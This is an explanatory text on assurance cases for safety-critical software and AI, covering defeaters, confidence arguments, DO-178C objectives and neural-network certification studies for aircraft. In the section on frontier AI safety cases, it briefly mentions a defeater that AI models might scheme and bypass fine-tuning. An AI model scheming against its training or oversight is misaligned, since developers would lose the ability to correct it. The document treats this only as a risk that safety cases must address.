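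The electric light example shows a proper conversion. The defeater was that the bulb, switch or wiring might work now but soon fail. Bloomfield and colleagues outline a revised case in which a new step near the top defines an "OK" light as one that works now and should keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The argument then splits into present and future branches, and the defeater's old subcase becomes the future one. Its claims change from negative to positive, and "or" changes to "and", because all three parts have to last for the light to keep working. The electrician still has to find evidence about the switch and the wiring.

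Bloomfield and colleagues developed the defeater at length only to illustrate their rules. In normal practice, they would record "light could fail in the near future" as an assumption. This would immediately sustain the defeater, and they would start revising the case.

### Four ways to close the traceability gap

The developers of the untraceable image classifier could close the gap in four ways, with different results for the case.

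| Outcome | What the developers add to the case | Are traces still missing? | Status of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met as written | A claim that each requirement traces to its implementation, with trace records | No | Met |
| Met by other means | A claim that other evidence serves the purpose of the traces | Yes | Unmet, unless the authority accepts the alternative |
| Shown not to apply | A claim that the objective does not cover this classifier | Yes | Not applicable |
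| Waived | A residual risk, with a justification | Yes | Unmet, with permission |

To meet the objective as written, the developers would need either a new way to trace the network or a different kind of classifier, such as conventional code that engineers can trace line by line. The trace records would then refute "traceability is missing". But if they changed the classifier, their accuracy results would apply only to the old one, and they would have to repeat the tests before the top claim could become true again.

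"Met by other means" here refers to aiming at the purpose behind the traceability objectives, because no activity, including the substitutes DO-178C permits, can achieve the objectives themselves for a trained network. The classifier's developers might claim that tests traced to each requirement, together with a monitor that rejects outputs outside set limits, give enough assurance for this use. Good evidence for that claim could restore the safety claim, but the claim of compliance would stay false unless the certification authority agreed to accept the alternative.

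If a failure of the classifier would have only minor effects, the developers could show that the objective does not apply. The software would be at Level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements. The evidence would come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system. It would also support the safety claim, since a classifier with untraced behaviour could do little harm in that role. If the operator later gave the classifier a more critical job, the claim that the objective does not apply would fail. Collins Aerospace's argument that traceability is irrelevant to machine learning would not be enough, because it is a reason to change the standard, and the objective still applies to software at higher levels.

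A waiver allows a project to go ahead without meeting the objective, but it provides no evidence about the classifier. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, projects often list waivers and non-compliances with a justification of why they do not affect overall safety. That justification is a claim that needs support. If the developers have evidence that the tests and the monitor are enough, they can add it to the case and so meet the purpose of the objective by other means. Without such evidence, the gap remains, even though someone has accepted it.

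Some waivers do not weaken the safety claim. Adelard gives the example of a project that waives a privacy requirement for training data in order to make the system as safe as possible. The requirement protects the people in the data, so waiving it raises an ethical and perhaps a legal question but removes no support from the safety argument.

### Must every defeater become a claim?

The aim of the 2021 templates is to convert every defeater in the example into a supported claim. Under the later, less restrictive rules in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a two-page summary of the method, developers must eventually refute each ordinary defeater or accept it as a residual risk. They need not turn each one into a positive claim.

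A defeater that proves to be a false alarm need not be turned into a supported claim, because the original argument was sound. Suppose a reviewer enters the defeater "the test images do not represent night operations" and supports it with the claim that the engineers collected every image by day. The developers could add a second-level defeater against that claim, citing camera logs as evidence that a third of the images came from night flights. If they only replied "the test images do represent night operations", they would be denying a denial, which Bloomfield and colleagues warn achieves nothing. They advise that a second-level defeater should usually dispute something in the subcase of the first.

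In their prose, Bloomfield and colleagues treat the first defeater as refuted once the second has a good subcase. Their propagation rules are stricter. Under them, an ordinary second-level defeater can only make the first unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the main argument. To refute the first defeater, the developers need an exact defeater or strong contrary evidence directly beneath it.

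When developers revise a case because of a sustained defeater, they can convert the defeater into a supported claim, as with the light, or remove the disputed part of the argument. For example, they might ban night flights and limit the safety claim to daytime use. The images would still not represent night operations, but this would no longer affect the claim. For defeaters that reveal a flaw in the system itself, Bloomfield and colleagues mention a monitor that detects the hazardous condition during operation and masks it.

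Acceptance is the easiest option to misuse, because the developers can record it without new evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues allow it only for a flaw that is "suitably insignificant", and Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to eliminate all but negligible risks. The developers could therefore accept the missing traces only if they could show that any behaviour the tests had missed was unlikely or would do little harm. They might be able to show this for a classifier that sorts maintenance photographs, but are very unlikely to for one that detects other aircraft.

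### Keeping a record of the repair

Once the developers have repaired the case, a sustained defeater should no longer apply to it. If they keep it as a comment marked "addressed", Bloomfield and colleagues recommend also describing the original problem and its solution. Even so, the comment may confuse later readers, because it criticises an argument that is no longer there.

The alternative is to rewrite the subcase so that it refutes the defeater for the revised case. This is easier to follow and lets a reviewer check that the repair worked. But unless the developers also keep the history, nobody can tell that the defeater was once true.

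Adelard's template for system changes includes a settled and an unsettled defeater. The settled one, about changes to parts without machine learning, no longer applies, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding it but keeping it on record. The unsettled one, about re-verification after a change, stays in the diagram as a defeater because the new evidence may not be enough to convert it into a supported claim.

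Not everyone thinks regulators should see the record of defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues quote their colleague Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But evaluators may want to know whether the developers considered counterarguments. Developers can accommodate both views by hiding the defeaters without deleting them.

### When conversion hides a gap

Bloomfield and colleagues caution that mitigation may reduce a defeater's impact without removing the defeater. In other cases, developers have changed their claim to fit the evidence. Under the three-valued rules, a defeater either blocks its target or has no effect, so converting a partly answered defeater into a supported claim removes the unanswered part from the graph.

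The traceability defeater shows how this can happen. Complete traces help to show that the developers have implemented every requirement and nothing else. Extra tests traced to the requirements are good evidence that every requirement has been implemented, but weak evidence that nothing else has, because a test written from a requirement checks for the behaviour that the requirement describes. If the developers convert the whole defeater into "extra testing makes up for the missing traces", the concern about unintended behaviour disappears from the case. It would be more accurate to split the defeater, convert the part about missing functions, and leave the part about unintended functions open until a monitor or other evidence addresses it.

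Narrowing a requirement can also hide a gap. If a vehicle's sensor often misses cyclists at night, the developers can limit the requirement to daytime so that the sensor meets it, but the vehicle is no safer unless its users keep it off the road after dark. Adelard therefore wants developers to explain such limits clearly to the duty holder (the person responsible for accepting the risk) and to pass them on to users, for example through training.

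Bloomfield and colleagues note that a case might need additional claims about how much confidence remains after each conversion. They left these claims out of Adelard's diagrams for readability and suggest putting them in the accompanying text. A duty holder who looked only at the converted diagram would see three supported claims and no sign of the remaining doubt.

### Deciding which defeater to settle first

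In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain why the order in which developers investigate defeaters matters for the most capable general-purpose AI models. They apply the same rule, that the top claim remains unsupported until the developers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. But a sustained defeater can force a redesign, and the later the developers find it, the more work on the old design they may lose. If the model is already in use, finding a serious flaw sooner also shortens the time people are exposed to it.

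Their method has three steps. Developers first take up defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as a challenge to a reasoning step. Next come those that would require the widest changes to the system or the case if sustained. The developers give each remaining defeater a score and start with the highest:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the estimated chance that the defeater will be sustained. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developers refuted the defeater. Effort is the work needed to sustain or refute it. All three range from 0 to 1, and the developers choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

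The worked example comes from a safety case about criminals using an AI model for cyberattacks. The developer claims that it would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. Defeater D1 is that new types of attack launched without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. Defeater D2 is that managers under pressure to keep the model online may not follow the shutdown procedure.

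To find each defeater's impact, Barrett and colleagues multiply the confidence values for seven parts of the argument, which gives 0.17 for the seven-day claim. Refuting D1 would raise this to 0.25, and refuting D2 would raise it to 0.20. All the inputs are invented for illustration, and the weights are all 1.

| | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: attacks go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
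| D2: managers delay the shutdown | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developers would therefore investigate D1 first. If it were sustained, they might reduce the model's ability to carry out new kinds of attack and then collect new evidence. If D2 were sustained, they might give an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. Either change could lead to a new positive claim, but the developers would need evidence for it. For the oversight change, this could be a drill in which the authority ordered a shutdown and the managers complied.

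The impact values hardly affect the result. Without them, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, in the same order. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the impact values are much smaller than the probabilities, and recommend testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. But the weight on effort, w₃, cannot change the ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. Barrett and colleagues meant the weights to reflect differences such as a shortage of staff, but doubling w₃ would halve every score and leave the order unchanged.

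The order can also depend on how developers apply the first step. D2 attacks the side claim that a test of the shutdown procedure was realistic. Barrett and colleagues count side claims separately from reasoning steps, so D2 goes on to scoring. A team that treated a side claim as part of the reasoning step it justifies could reasonably put D2 first, whatever its score.

To get more realistic probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The instances gave estimates in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the answers after each round. They estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters from a published cyber misuse case would be sustained. The panel's estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters, and 19% for the possibility that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning.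 Because seven of the estimates are so close together, the ranking would depend mostly on the developers' own estimates of effort.

The scoring formula also treats defeaters as independent, which Barrett and colleagues recognise as a limitation. One evaluation might settle two defeaters, or a redesign prompted by D1 might make D2 irrelevant.

Accepting a defeater as a residual risk is especially difficult in this field. Suppose the developers believe that monitoring will eventually detect new kinds of attack, but perhaps not within a day. To accept the remaining doubt, they have to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much harm it could do before anyone notices. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can do this convincingly for a type of attack nobody has seen. They suggest developers might instead argue that the affected systems are resilient enough to withstand it.

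It is also unclear how much confidence developers gain by settling a defeater. For their scoring method, Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting a defeater raises confidence in the top claim, but elsewhere they leave open whether it only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised the doubt. Even a large gain from one defeater may add little confidence in the whole case. They calculate that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts.

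## Reading the standards: how a secondary case supports a primary one

Once developers have refuted, converted or accepted every defeater, the primary case gives a regulator reasons to believe that the system is safe. The regulator may still wonder how far to trust those reasons. An inexperienced engineer may have run the tests, or the hazard list may describe an earlier design. A secondary case addresses such doubts. It has no settled name, but most writers call it a confidence argument.

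### Separate arguments for safety and confidence

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed separating the safety argument from the confidence argument. They thought authors were putting anything that might bear on safety into a single argument, which became so long that readers lost track of how each item related to a hazard. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) develops their proposal. Its test for including an item in the safety argument is whether the item has a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. "The relief valve opens at the set pressure" passes this test, but "The engineer who tested the valve is qualified" does not, because the engineer's qualifications have no effect on the valve. The claim about the engineer belongs in the confidence argument, where every claim concerns some part of the safety argument, such as the valve's test report.

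An assurance claim point shows where the two arguments meet. In GSN it is a small black rectangle on a link, with a name that refers to a confidence argument drawn elsewhere. On a link between a goal and its supporting goals, it marks the assertion that the supporting goals are sufficient. On a link to background information, such as a hazard list, the assertion is that the information is right for this system, and on a link to evidence, it is that the evidence is good enough for the goal. Authors can also attach a claim point to a document and argue that the document is trustworthy, since a stress test may be the right kind of test but carelessly done.

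The confidence argument at a claim point gives reasons to believe the assertion, identifies the remaining uncertainties and argues that they are tolerable. GSN users call such an uncertainty an assurance deficit, which Rushby treats as another name for a defeater. A deficit shows where evidence against the claim might turn up. For example, if nobody has analysed the order in which a program executes its statements, the program may contain an infinite loop, so the claim that it always returns a value is in doubt.

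SCSC illustrate the method with a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument refers to a design document, and one claim point concerns whether that document describes the pumps patients use. A patient might have modified a pump, but there are no reports of this, and the pump's built-in checks would probably detect it. Another concerns whether the document is accurate, which is in doubt because a relatively inexperienced engineer wrote it. The developers respond with an independent review, which gives a regulator a better reason to rely on the document but makes the pump safer only if it finds a mistake.

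Developers do not need a claim point on every link. SCSC advises them to choose the assertions that matter most or are hardest to justify, then combine the separate pieces into one overall confidence argument. They can then check the overall argument for weaknesses shared by several lines of argument, such as a faulty simulator used in two sets of tests.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, prefer to keep each confidence argument beside the step it supports, under a node they call a "rationale". They argue that confidence depends on context, since a test method that works for one software module may be inadequate for one that uses concurrent programming. In their example, the developers claim that a software function works because it passed its module tests. A reviewer might doubt that the testing process was reliable or that the method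 was sufficient, or suspect that operators have reported errors nobody fixed. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński answer each doubt with a confidence claim. The suspected errors should instead be addressed in the main argument, because an unfixed error would rebut the main claim.

There is little evidence on whether separation makes cases easier to review. SCSC give reasons and an invented example, but no comparison of reviewers using both layouts. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński reviewed a draft assurance case for an infusion pump, with over 600 elements, and found 127 defeaters. Only one was a premise that should have been in a confidence argument. This does not show that such clutter is rare, because the draft included little about confidence.

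### A confidence case made of defeaters

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) keeps the separate confidence case but builds it from defeaters. It distinguishes between justification for a claim, which comes from the argument and evidence, and justification for believing the claim, which comes from finding and eliminating reasons for doubt. The top claim of the confidence case is that the developers have eliminated every defeater at a particular claim point, and the case has one branch each for rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters.

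The worked example is a program with four blocks of code. The developers claim that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the block fail every time it runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully.

- An egregious error in any of the four blocks would rebut the claim. The test rules out three of these errors but not the one in block 3.
- An undercutting defeater would be a flaw in the rule that if every block has run successfully, none contains an egregious error. A short proof eliminates this defeater, because the rule follows from the definition of an egregious error.
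- Three undermining defeaters remain: the test oracle may be wrong, the results may come from an old version, or the record of which blocks ran may be incorrect.

Goodenough and colleagues summarise the position as 4/8, meaning that the developers have eliminated four of the eight defeaters, not that the claim is 50% likely to be true.

In this example, the 2024 propagation rules would instead make the claim about all four blocks unsupported in the primary case, because nobody has run block 3. Eliminating the other seven defeaters would not change that. Goodenough and colleagues put all doubts about a claim in the confidence case, including the doubts that leave a claim unsupported. Developers who follow the 2024 rules have to enter the doubts that leave a claim unsupported in the primary case, so their secondary case will be much smaller.

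### The argument behind DO-178C

DO-178C contains material for both kinds of argument but does not label them. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes an early stage of the work that led to *Explicate ’78*. An earlier MITRE Corporation project had turned the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, into an assurance case by following its chapters. One subclaim, for example, was that the developers had executed the planning process. Holloway wanted to recover the reasons behind the objectives, so he decided not to follow the chapters or tables. He studied DO-178C alongside its companion document, DO-248C, which had a new section on rationale.

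Holloway first tried to make every objective a claim in either a correctness argument or a confidence argument. This proved too simple, because some objectives only provide context for the other claims. He then sorted the objectives into three groups.

Objectives in the primary argument concern the software itself. For example, the executable code must comply with the high-level requirements, and if it doesn't, the software is not correct. Objectives in the confidence argument include having a system for reporting problems and controlling changes, and running tests that reach every statement in the code. Software can be correct even if the tests missed some statements, but reaching them all gives people more reason to believe it is correct. Context objectives include getting the certification authority to agree to the developer's plan.

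| Level | Primary | Confidence | Context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 36 | 14 | 71 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 14 | 69 |
| C | 18 | 31 | 14 | 63 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 8 | 26 |

Primary objectives make up about 30% of the total at every level, while the share of confidence objectives rises from 38% at Level D to 51% at Level A. By this classification, about half of DO-178C's objectives for the most critical software serve to justify trust in the argument for correctness. Holloway called the classification preliminary and expected some objectives to change category. He also counted 63 objectives for Level C, while the final report has 62.

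The draft primary argument for Level D is that the software is acceptably safe because it correctly implements the system requirements. It assumes that those requirements are valid and sufficient, which engineers must establish outside DO-178C. The top goal has two subgoals: the high-level requirements satisfy the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. One confidence argument concerns whether the developers' documents are adequate evidence for these goals. It depends on adequate testing, which at Level D means only that the tests cover the high-level requirements, and on six configuration management objectives that also apply at every higher level.

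In the final version, Holloway and Graydon extend the Level D confidence argument to planning, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. They add arguments about low-level requirements and software architecture at Level C, and about independence at Levels B and A. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but requires independence for 12 more, so the main difference between the two levels is who does the checking.

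Holloway puts traceability in the primary argument, as one of three subgoals for the high-level requirements, probably because "traceable" covers both a property of the requirements and the records that demonstrate it. If a high-level requirement has no source in the system requirements, the developers have added a function nobody asked for, which is a fault in the software. Software without the records may still be correct, but the developers cannot show that it is free of such faults.

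Rushby reads the objective similarly. In his view, reviews of the high-level requirements establish that these requirements include everything in the system requirements and nothing else, and he uses traceability for the "nothing else" part. He also points out that the objective's title and explanation seem to describe tracing in opposite directions. The title suggests a check for additions, while the explanation describes a check that the developers carried every system requirement forward.

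### Where a missed objective belongs

SCSC add a conformance argument, which gives reasons to believe that the developers have met a standard. Its first-level subclaims follow the standard's requirements. The safety argument, not the conformance argument, addresses whether the risk is low enough. SCSC call it the risk argument because the method also applies to properties such as security. When an objective concerns a safety feature or a test method, the conformance argument can refer to the relevant part of the risk or confidence argument instead of repeating it.

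A missed objective therefore always defeats a claim in the conformance argument. Its other effects depend on its purpose:

| Missed objective | Effect outside the conformance argument |
|---|---|
| Traceability of requirements | Removes support from the risk argument |
| Tests that reach every statement | Weakens the confidence argument |
| Agreement with the certification authority on the plan | Changes the context, but not necessarily the case for safety |

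The table applies SCSC's division to Holloway's classification, and a developer might have reasons to classify an objective differently. For example, a project might rely on statement coverage as its only evidence that the code contains no unintended functions. Failing to meet the coverage objective would then leave a gap in the risk argument.

SCSC also warn that developers can meet the letter of a standard but not its intent. For example, a neural network can reach 100% code coverage with one random input. This result supports the conformance argument but adds almost nothing to the confidence argument. A good confidence argument also cannot repair the conformance argument. If traces are missing, the skill of the testers does not provide them.

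### Adelard's pattern: from c1 to c2

Adelard's 2021 templates include a pattern for showing how doubts change confidence in a claim. The developers begin with claim X, held with confidence c1, which might come from a statistical test. They list defeaters, such as assumptions that could be wrong, and evaluate them to get an additional doubt, d. A calculation step combines c1 and d to support the same claim with a new confidence, c2. A side claim must justify the method of calculation.

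Bloomfield and colleagues do not give a formula and call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. One cautious calculation uses the probability d that a defeater is true and the probability c1 that X is true if the defeater is false. If the developers assume nothing about X when the defeater is true, then

P(X) ≥ c1 × (1 − d)

and they can take the right-hand side as c2. Suppose tests give 95% confidence that the image classifier meets its accuracy requirement, provided the test images represent the conditions of use. If there is a 10% chance that they do not, c2 is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. If the developers check the images and reduce that chance to 1%, c2 rises to about 94%. Checking the images can never raise it above 95%. To go higher, the developers need to increase c1, for example by running more tests.

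In this pattern, resolving a defeater restores the confidence it had removed. Bloomfield and colleagues expect many projects to work without numbers, by mitigating the defeaters until none is significant. Then c2 effectively equals c1, and the developers might describe both as "adequate". The side claim also has to rule out double counting. If the engineers who estimated c1 had already allowed for unrepresentative images, subtracting the same doubt again would make c2 too low.

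Another Adelard pattern addresses whether the evidence can be trusted. It splits the claim that evidence demonstrates X into two subclaims, that the evidence purports to show X and that it is trustworthy. Competent people, a good process, configuration management and adequate security can all support the second subclaim. When the same reasons apply throughout a case, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest moving them to a separate top-level claim, which would amount to a secondary case. They also warn of a regress, because evidence about the evidence needs to be trustworthy too.

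### Soundness before probability

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, fix the order of assessment so that assessors cannot use numbers like c2 to offset a gap in one place with high confidence elsewhere. Assessors first decide whether the case is sound, which is a yes-or-no question. The argument must work as a logical proof, and the evidence at the bottom must be strong enough to cross a threshold. They calculate probabilities for the claims only if the case is sound.

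During development, engineers may tolerate uninvestigated doubts, and may assume that missing parts of the case are good so that they can assess the rest. By the final evaluation, they must have resolved those doubts and supplied the missing parts. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities mainly for judging residual doubts and for less critical systems, where developers may accept lower confidence to save effort.

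The order matters because a team can be highly confident in the wrong claim. Its secondary case might give excellent reasons to be 99% confident that the classifier passed its tests, but that confidence does not resolve an open defeater that challenges whether passing the tests is enough for safety.

SCSC are more permissive and allow strong arguments and evidence in one part of a case to compensate for a shortfall in confidence in another. The two positions are compatible if each part already has adequate support and the shortfall is only a matter of degree. However, if developers want to use other evidence to answer a defeater, Assurance 2.0 requires them to put that evidence in the primary case, where reviewers can check whether it does so.

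Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", which records how they understand the system, how they assess the case and whether they would deploy the system. Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes call this statement the "case about the case" or "metacase". It differs from a confidence argument because the evaluators write it and may use it to reject the primary case.

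### A secondary case for the image classifier

Suppose the developers of the untraceable classifier have answered the traceability defeater in the primary case with requirement-based tests and a monitor. Reviewers have accepted that the two together are enough, so the top claim is true.

The developers then write a secondary case whose top claim is that the test results and the reviewers' judgement deserve confidence. One subclaim is that the reviewers are competent. The evidence might be their experience with neural networks and the flaws they have found in earlier cases. If one of them is an expert in aviation software but new to machine learning, the developers could add a second reviewer who has worked on image classifiers. This resembles the independent review of the insulin pump's design document.

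Another subclaim is that the testers were independent. Staff records could show that the testers did not help build the classifier, and test logs that they chose the images themselves. But if they took those images from the supplier that provided the training data, the test and training sets might lack the same kinds of object. The developers would then have to collect images from elsewhere or explain why the shared source does not matter.

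| Traceability defeater | Secondary case | Value of the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Strong | Unsupported |
| Answered | None | True |
| Answered | Strong | True, with recorded reasons to trust the tests and reviews |
| Answered | Shows that the testers were not independent | True if the tests are strong enough anyway, otherwise unsupported |

In the first row, a strong secondary case does not help, because the testers' independence does not affect whether good test results are enough.

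In the last row, the developers have to decide how much the primary case relies on independence. If the evidence would be too weak without it, they should make independence a claim in the primary case, so that a doubt about the testers would block the top claim. If the tests would be strong enough even when run by the developers, independence can stay in the secondary case as an extra reason for confidence. Assurance 2.0 tends to put such matters in the primary case. For a hazard analysis, for example, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the main argument to include side claims that a competent team carried it out using accepted practice.

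### Rushby's objection

Rushby doubts that confidence claims have a clear logical role. He describes them as claims that strengthen belief if true but do not invalidate the conclusion if false. He argues that a claim that removes a particular source of doubt should be a premise, because the conclusion depends on it. He suspects that a claim that removes no particular doubt contributes nothing.

His argument concerns steps in which the subclaims strongly suggest the conclusion but do not entail it. Such a step must be missing some premise, *a*, that would complete it:

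a ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ ⊃ c

If the developers know what *a* is, they should add it. If they do not, they cannot estimate how large the gap is or how much a confidence claim reduces it. They may then keep adding confidence claims "just in case", with no way to tell when they have enough.

One of his examples is an argument that the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements because they comply with them and the algorithms are accurate. The argument is flawed because neither premise rules out extra functions. To repair it, traceability must be added as a premise rather than as a confidence claim.

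Rushby accepts confidence claims where evidence supports a claim, because people weigh several items of evidence together and do not need any one of them to complete a proof. He therefore accepts assurance claim points on links to evidence but rejects them on inferences and context. Even on links to evidence, he thinks many confidence claims would be better as ordinary evidence. For example, DO-178C requires independent reviews for some objectives, and he considers that independence a necessary part of the evidence.

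Holloway's example of statement coverage shows how a claim can increase confidence even though the conclusion could be true without it. Suppose that correct software always passes its tests, while faulty software passes 50% of the time if the tests reach only some of the statements and 10% of the time if they reach all of them. If we start out 50% confident that the software is correct, a pass raises our confidence to 67% with partial coverage and 91% with full coverage. The numbers are invented, but they show that full coverage adds confidence because it makes faulty software less likely to pass.

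This example concerns evidence, where Rushby already accepts confidence claims. The best reply to the rest of his objection applies the same reasoning to reviews. Even if every argument step is deductive, someone has to judge whether the subclaims entail the conclusion, and people make mistakes. A review is a kind of test. Competent reviewers are less likely to accept a flawed step, so their acceptance is better evidence that the step is sound, although their competence is not one of its premises. Rushby recommends vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view, to counter confirmation bias. That advice makes sense only if facts about the reviewers affect how far to trust an argument.

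Developers cannot tell from the reply how much confidence a good reviewer adds. To work that out, they would need to know how often similar reviewers accept flawed steps, which is harder to measure than how often faulty software passes a test.

It also does not justify every use of a claim point. Once SCSC has a confidence argument that the hazard list in its example is complete and correct, it drops that assumption from the risk argument. But if the list omits a serious hazard, showing that the developers have controlled every listed hazard does not show that the system is safe. Rushby keeps the completeness of the list as a premise, supported by evidence from the hazard analysis. This is safer under the 2024 rules because an open doubt about the list then blocks the top claim.

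## Certification case studies: what developers do when objectives cannot be met

The untraceable image classifier missed one objective, but developers of a real system must go through all of a standard's tables and decide how to handle every objective that does not fit the system. Dmitriev and colleagues have done this for neural networks in aircraft, first at Level D of DO-178C and then at Level C, where the traceability and coverage problems appear.

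### A first attempt at Level D

The Level D study analyzes standards and does not report on a finished system. Dmitriev and colleagues assumed that programmers would write the code from the frozen network, and that testers would check the code in the usual way against the written requirements above the network.

The conclusion that a developer can meet every applicable objective depends on how the network's weights are classified. DO-178C has a category for parameter data, meaning files such as configuration tables that change what software does without changing its code. Weights fit that description fairly well, but one objective for parameter data, which applies even at Level D, would require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they treat the weights as part of the design and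 exclude the objective. A reviewer who thought that weights were parameter data could attach a defeater to the claim that the objective does not apply.

### Two networks and a monitor

The team then built a system that finds airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft and identifies them. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, describe three versions:

- The first gives pilots information about signs. The pilots still watch for themselves, so the software is at Level D.
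- The second can trigger a warning or automatic braking, for example if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position sign without the controller's approval. It is at Level C.
- The third supports fully autonomous taxiing and would be at Level A or B.

The team had already completed the first version. The 2023 study covers the second and leaves the third for later.

For Level C, the developers added a second neural network and a safety monitor. The original network, YOLOv2, locates and classifies signs in a single stage. The new one, Faster R-CNN, first picks out regions that may contain a sign and then classifies them. Different people built the two networks, using MATLAB for one and Python for the other, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. These differences are meant to make the networks unlikely to fail in the same way.

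The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks name the same sign and place it in roughly the same part of the image. Each network draws a box around the sign, and the monitor calculates

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area the boxes cover

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The monitor marks the output as invalid if the IoU is below 0.32 or the networks name different signs. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.32 if they overlap by about half.

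Dmitriev and colleagues chose an IoU threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The average IoU on their test images was 0.66, and the curve they fitted to the results implies that about 2% of comparisons fall below the threshold. (The standard deviation they report, 0.54, must be a mistake, because IoU lies between 0 and 1 and so cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The fitted curve implies about 0.15.) A higher threshold would reject more of the badly placed boxes but also make the system unavailable more often.

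The safety argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the study does not report. Suppose each network misreads one sign in 100. If the errors were independent, both would misread the same sign one time in 10,000, and the monitor would catch the cases where their wrong answers differed. But if one in ten of the first network's errors came with an identical error in the second, wrong answers would get past the monitor one time in 1,000. Training on two simulators reduces the risk of shared errors, but both simulators might leave out the same things, such as a sign half covered by snow.

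The monitor also protects against wrong answers better than against missing ones, which matter just as much in a system meant to warn pilots. If one network sees a holding position sign and the other overlooks it, the monitor withholds the answer. If each network independently overlooked 5% of signs, the system would fail to report almost 10% of them. When the networks disagreed, pilots might learn that the output was invalid, but if both overlooked the sign, there would be no disagreement to flag.

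### The 23 objectives

The Level C analysis covers 23 objectives, including three from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. It leaves out the objectives the team had already addressed at Level D. It also omits those on source code, planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority, where Dmitriev and colleagues expect machine learning to make little difference.

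According to their summary, they met 14 objectives directly, covered four by testing the network models and justified five by the architecture. In their detailed table, however, only four of those five entries rely on the two networks and the monitor. The fifth concerns how the tests cover the links between software components. They think ordinary methods could meet this objective, but they left it out of the study.

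Dmitriev and colleagues do not write an assurance case or use defeaters. The last column below is therefore an interpretation of their results.

| Treatment of the objective | Number | Equivalent in an assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Met through reviews, tests or checks on the data | 14 | Supported claim |
| Tested on the network models instead of the executable code | 4 | Conversion by other means, if the code behaves like the models |
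| Justified by the second network and the monitor | 4 | Defeater answered by mitigation, with the objective still unmet |
| Left for ordinary methods outside the study | 1 | Claim with no support yet |

For some of the 14 claims, the team used unusual activities. Reviewers cannot check a network's accuracy and consistency by reading it, so the team tested it instead. DO-178C lets developers propose different activities, so a certification authority could accept that the team had met these objectives as written.

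The team also found a partial substitute for tracing weights. They wrote requirements for the images, specifying airports, weather, times of day and camera positions, then tagged each image and used a tool to link it to the requirements it served. The links show which conditions have few images. In one set of 552 images, 228 showed fair weather and only 48 showed snow. An engineer can use these counts to decide which images to add, but they don't show what the network learned from the images.

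The four objectives in the second row of the table concern tests of the executable code, including whether it complies with its low-level requirements. The team tested the networks before anyone converted them into code for aircraft hardware. To turn these missed objectives into supported claims, the developers would need a side claim that the code gives the same results as the networks. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same inputs through both and compare the outputs, but did not do it in this study. Under the 2024 propagation rules, the side claim would be unsupported, and so would every claim that depended on it.

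The four objectives that rely on mitigation are the hardest:

- Developers should be able to trace low-level requirements to high-level ones.
- They should identify any low-level requirements that have no source higher up, and report them to the people assessing safety.
- Their tests should cover the low-level requirements.
- Their tests should reach every statement in the code.

The first three objectives are infeasible for a trained network. The fourth is easy to meet, but the earlier study found that meeting it reveals almost nothing about a network's behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues give the same justification for all four, which is that the system has two dissimilar networks and a monitor.

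One justification may not address four different doubts equally well. The monitor is relevant to the doubt that a network might do something nobody asked for, because the other network is unlikely to do the same. It does not help show that the developers implemented every requirement, so the case has to rely on tests of the networks against the high-level requirements for that. A developer who entered the four gaps as defeaters would have to say which evidence addressed each one, and could then see that citing the architecture was not enough for all four.

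Dmitriev and colleagues also use the architecture to argue that developers can build both networks to Level D while the whole system remains at Level C, because each network checks the other. If an authority accepts this argument, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply to the networks, so the developers do not have to justify missing them. If the authority rejects it, the objectives remain unmet and the claim of compliance is false, however well the monitor works.

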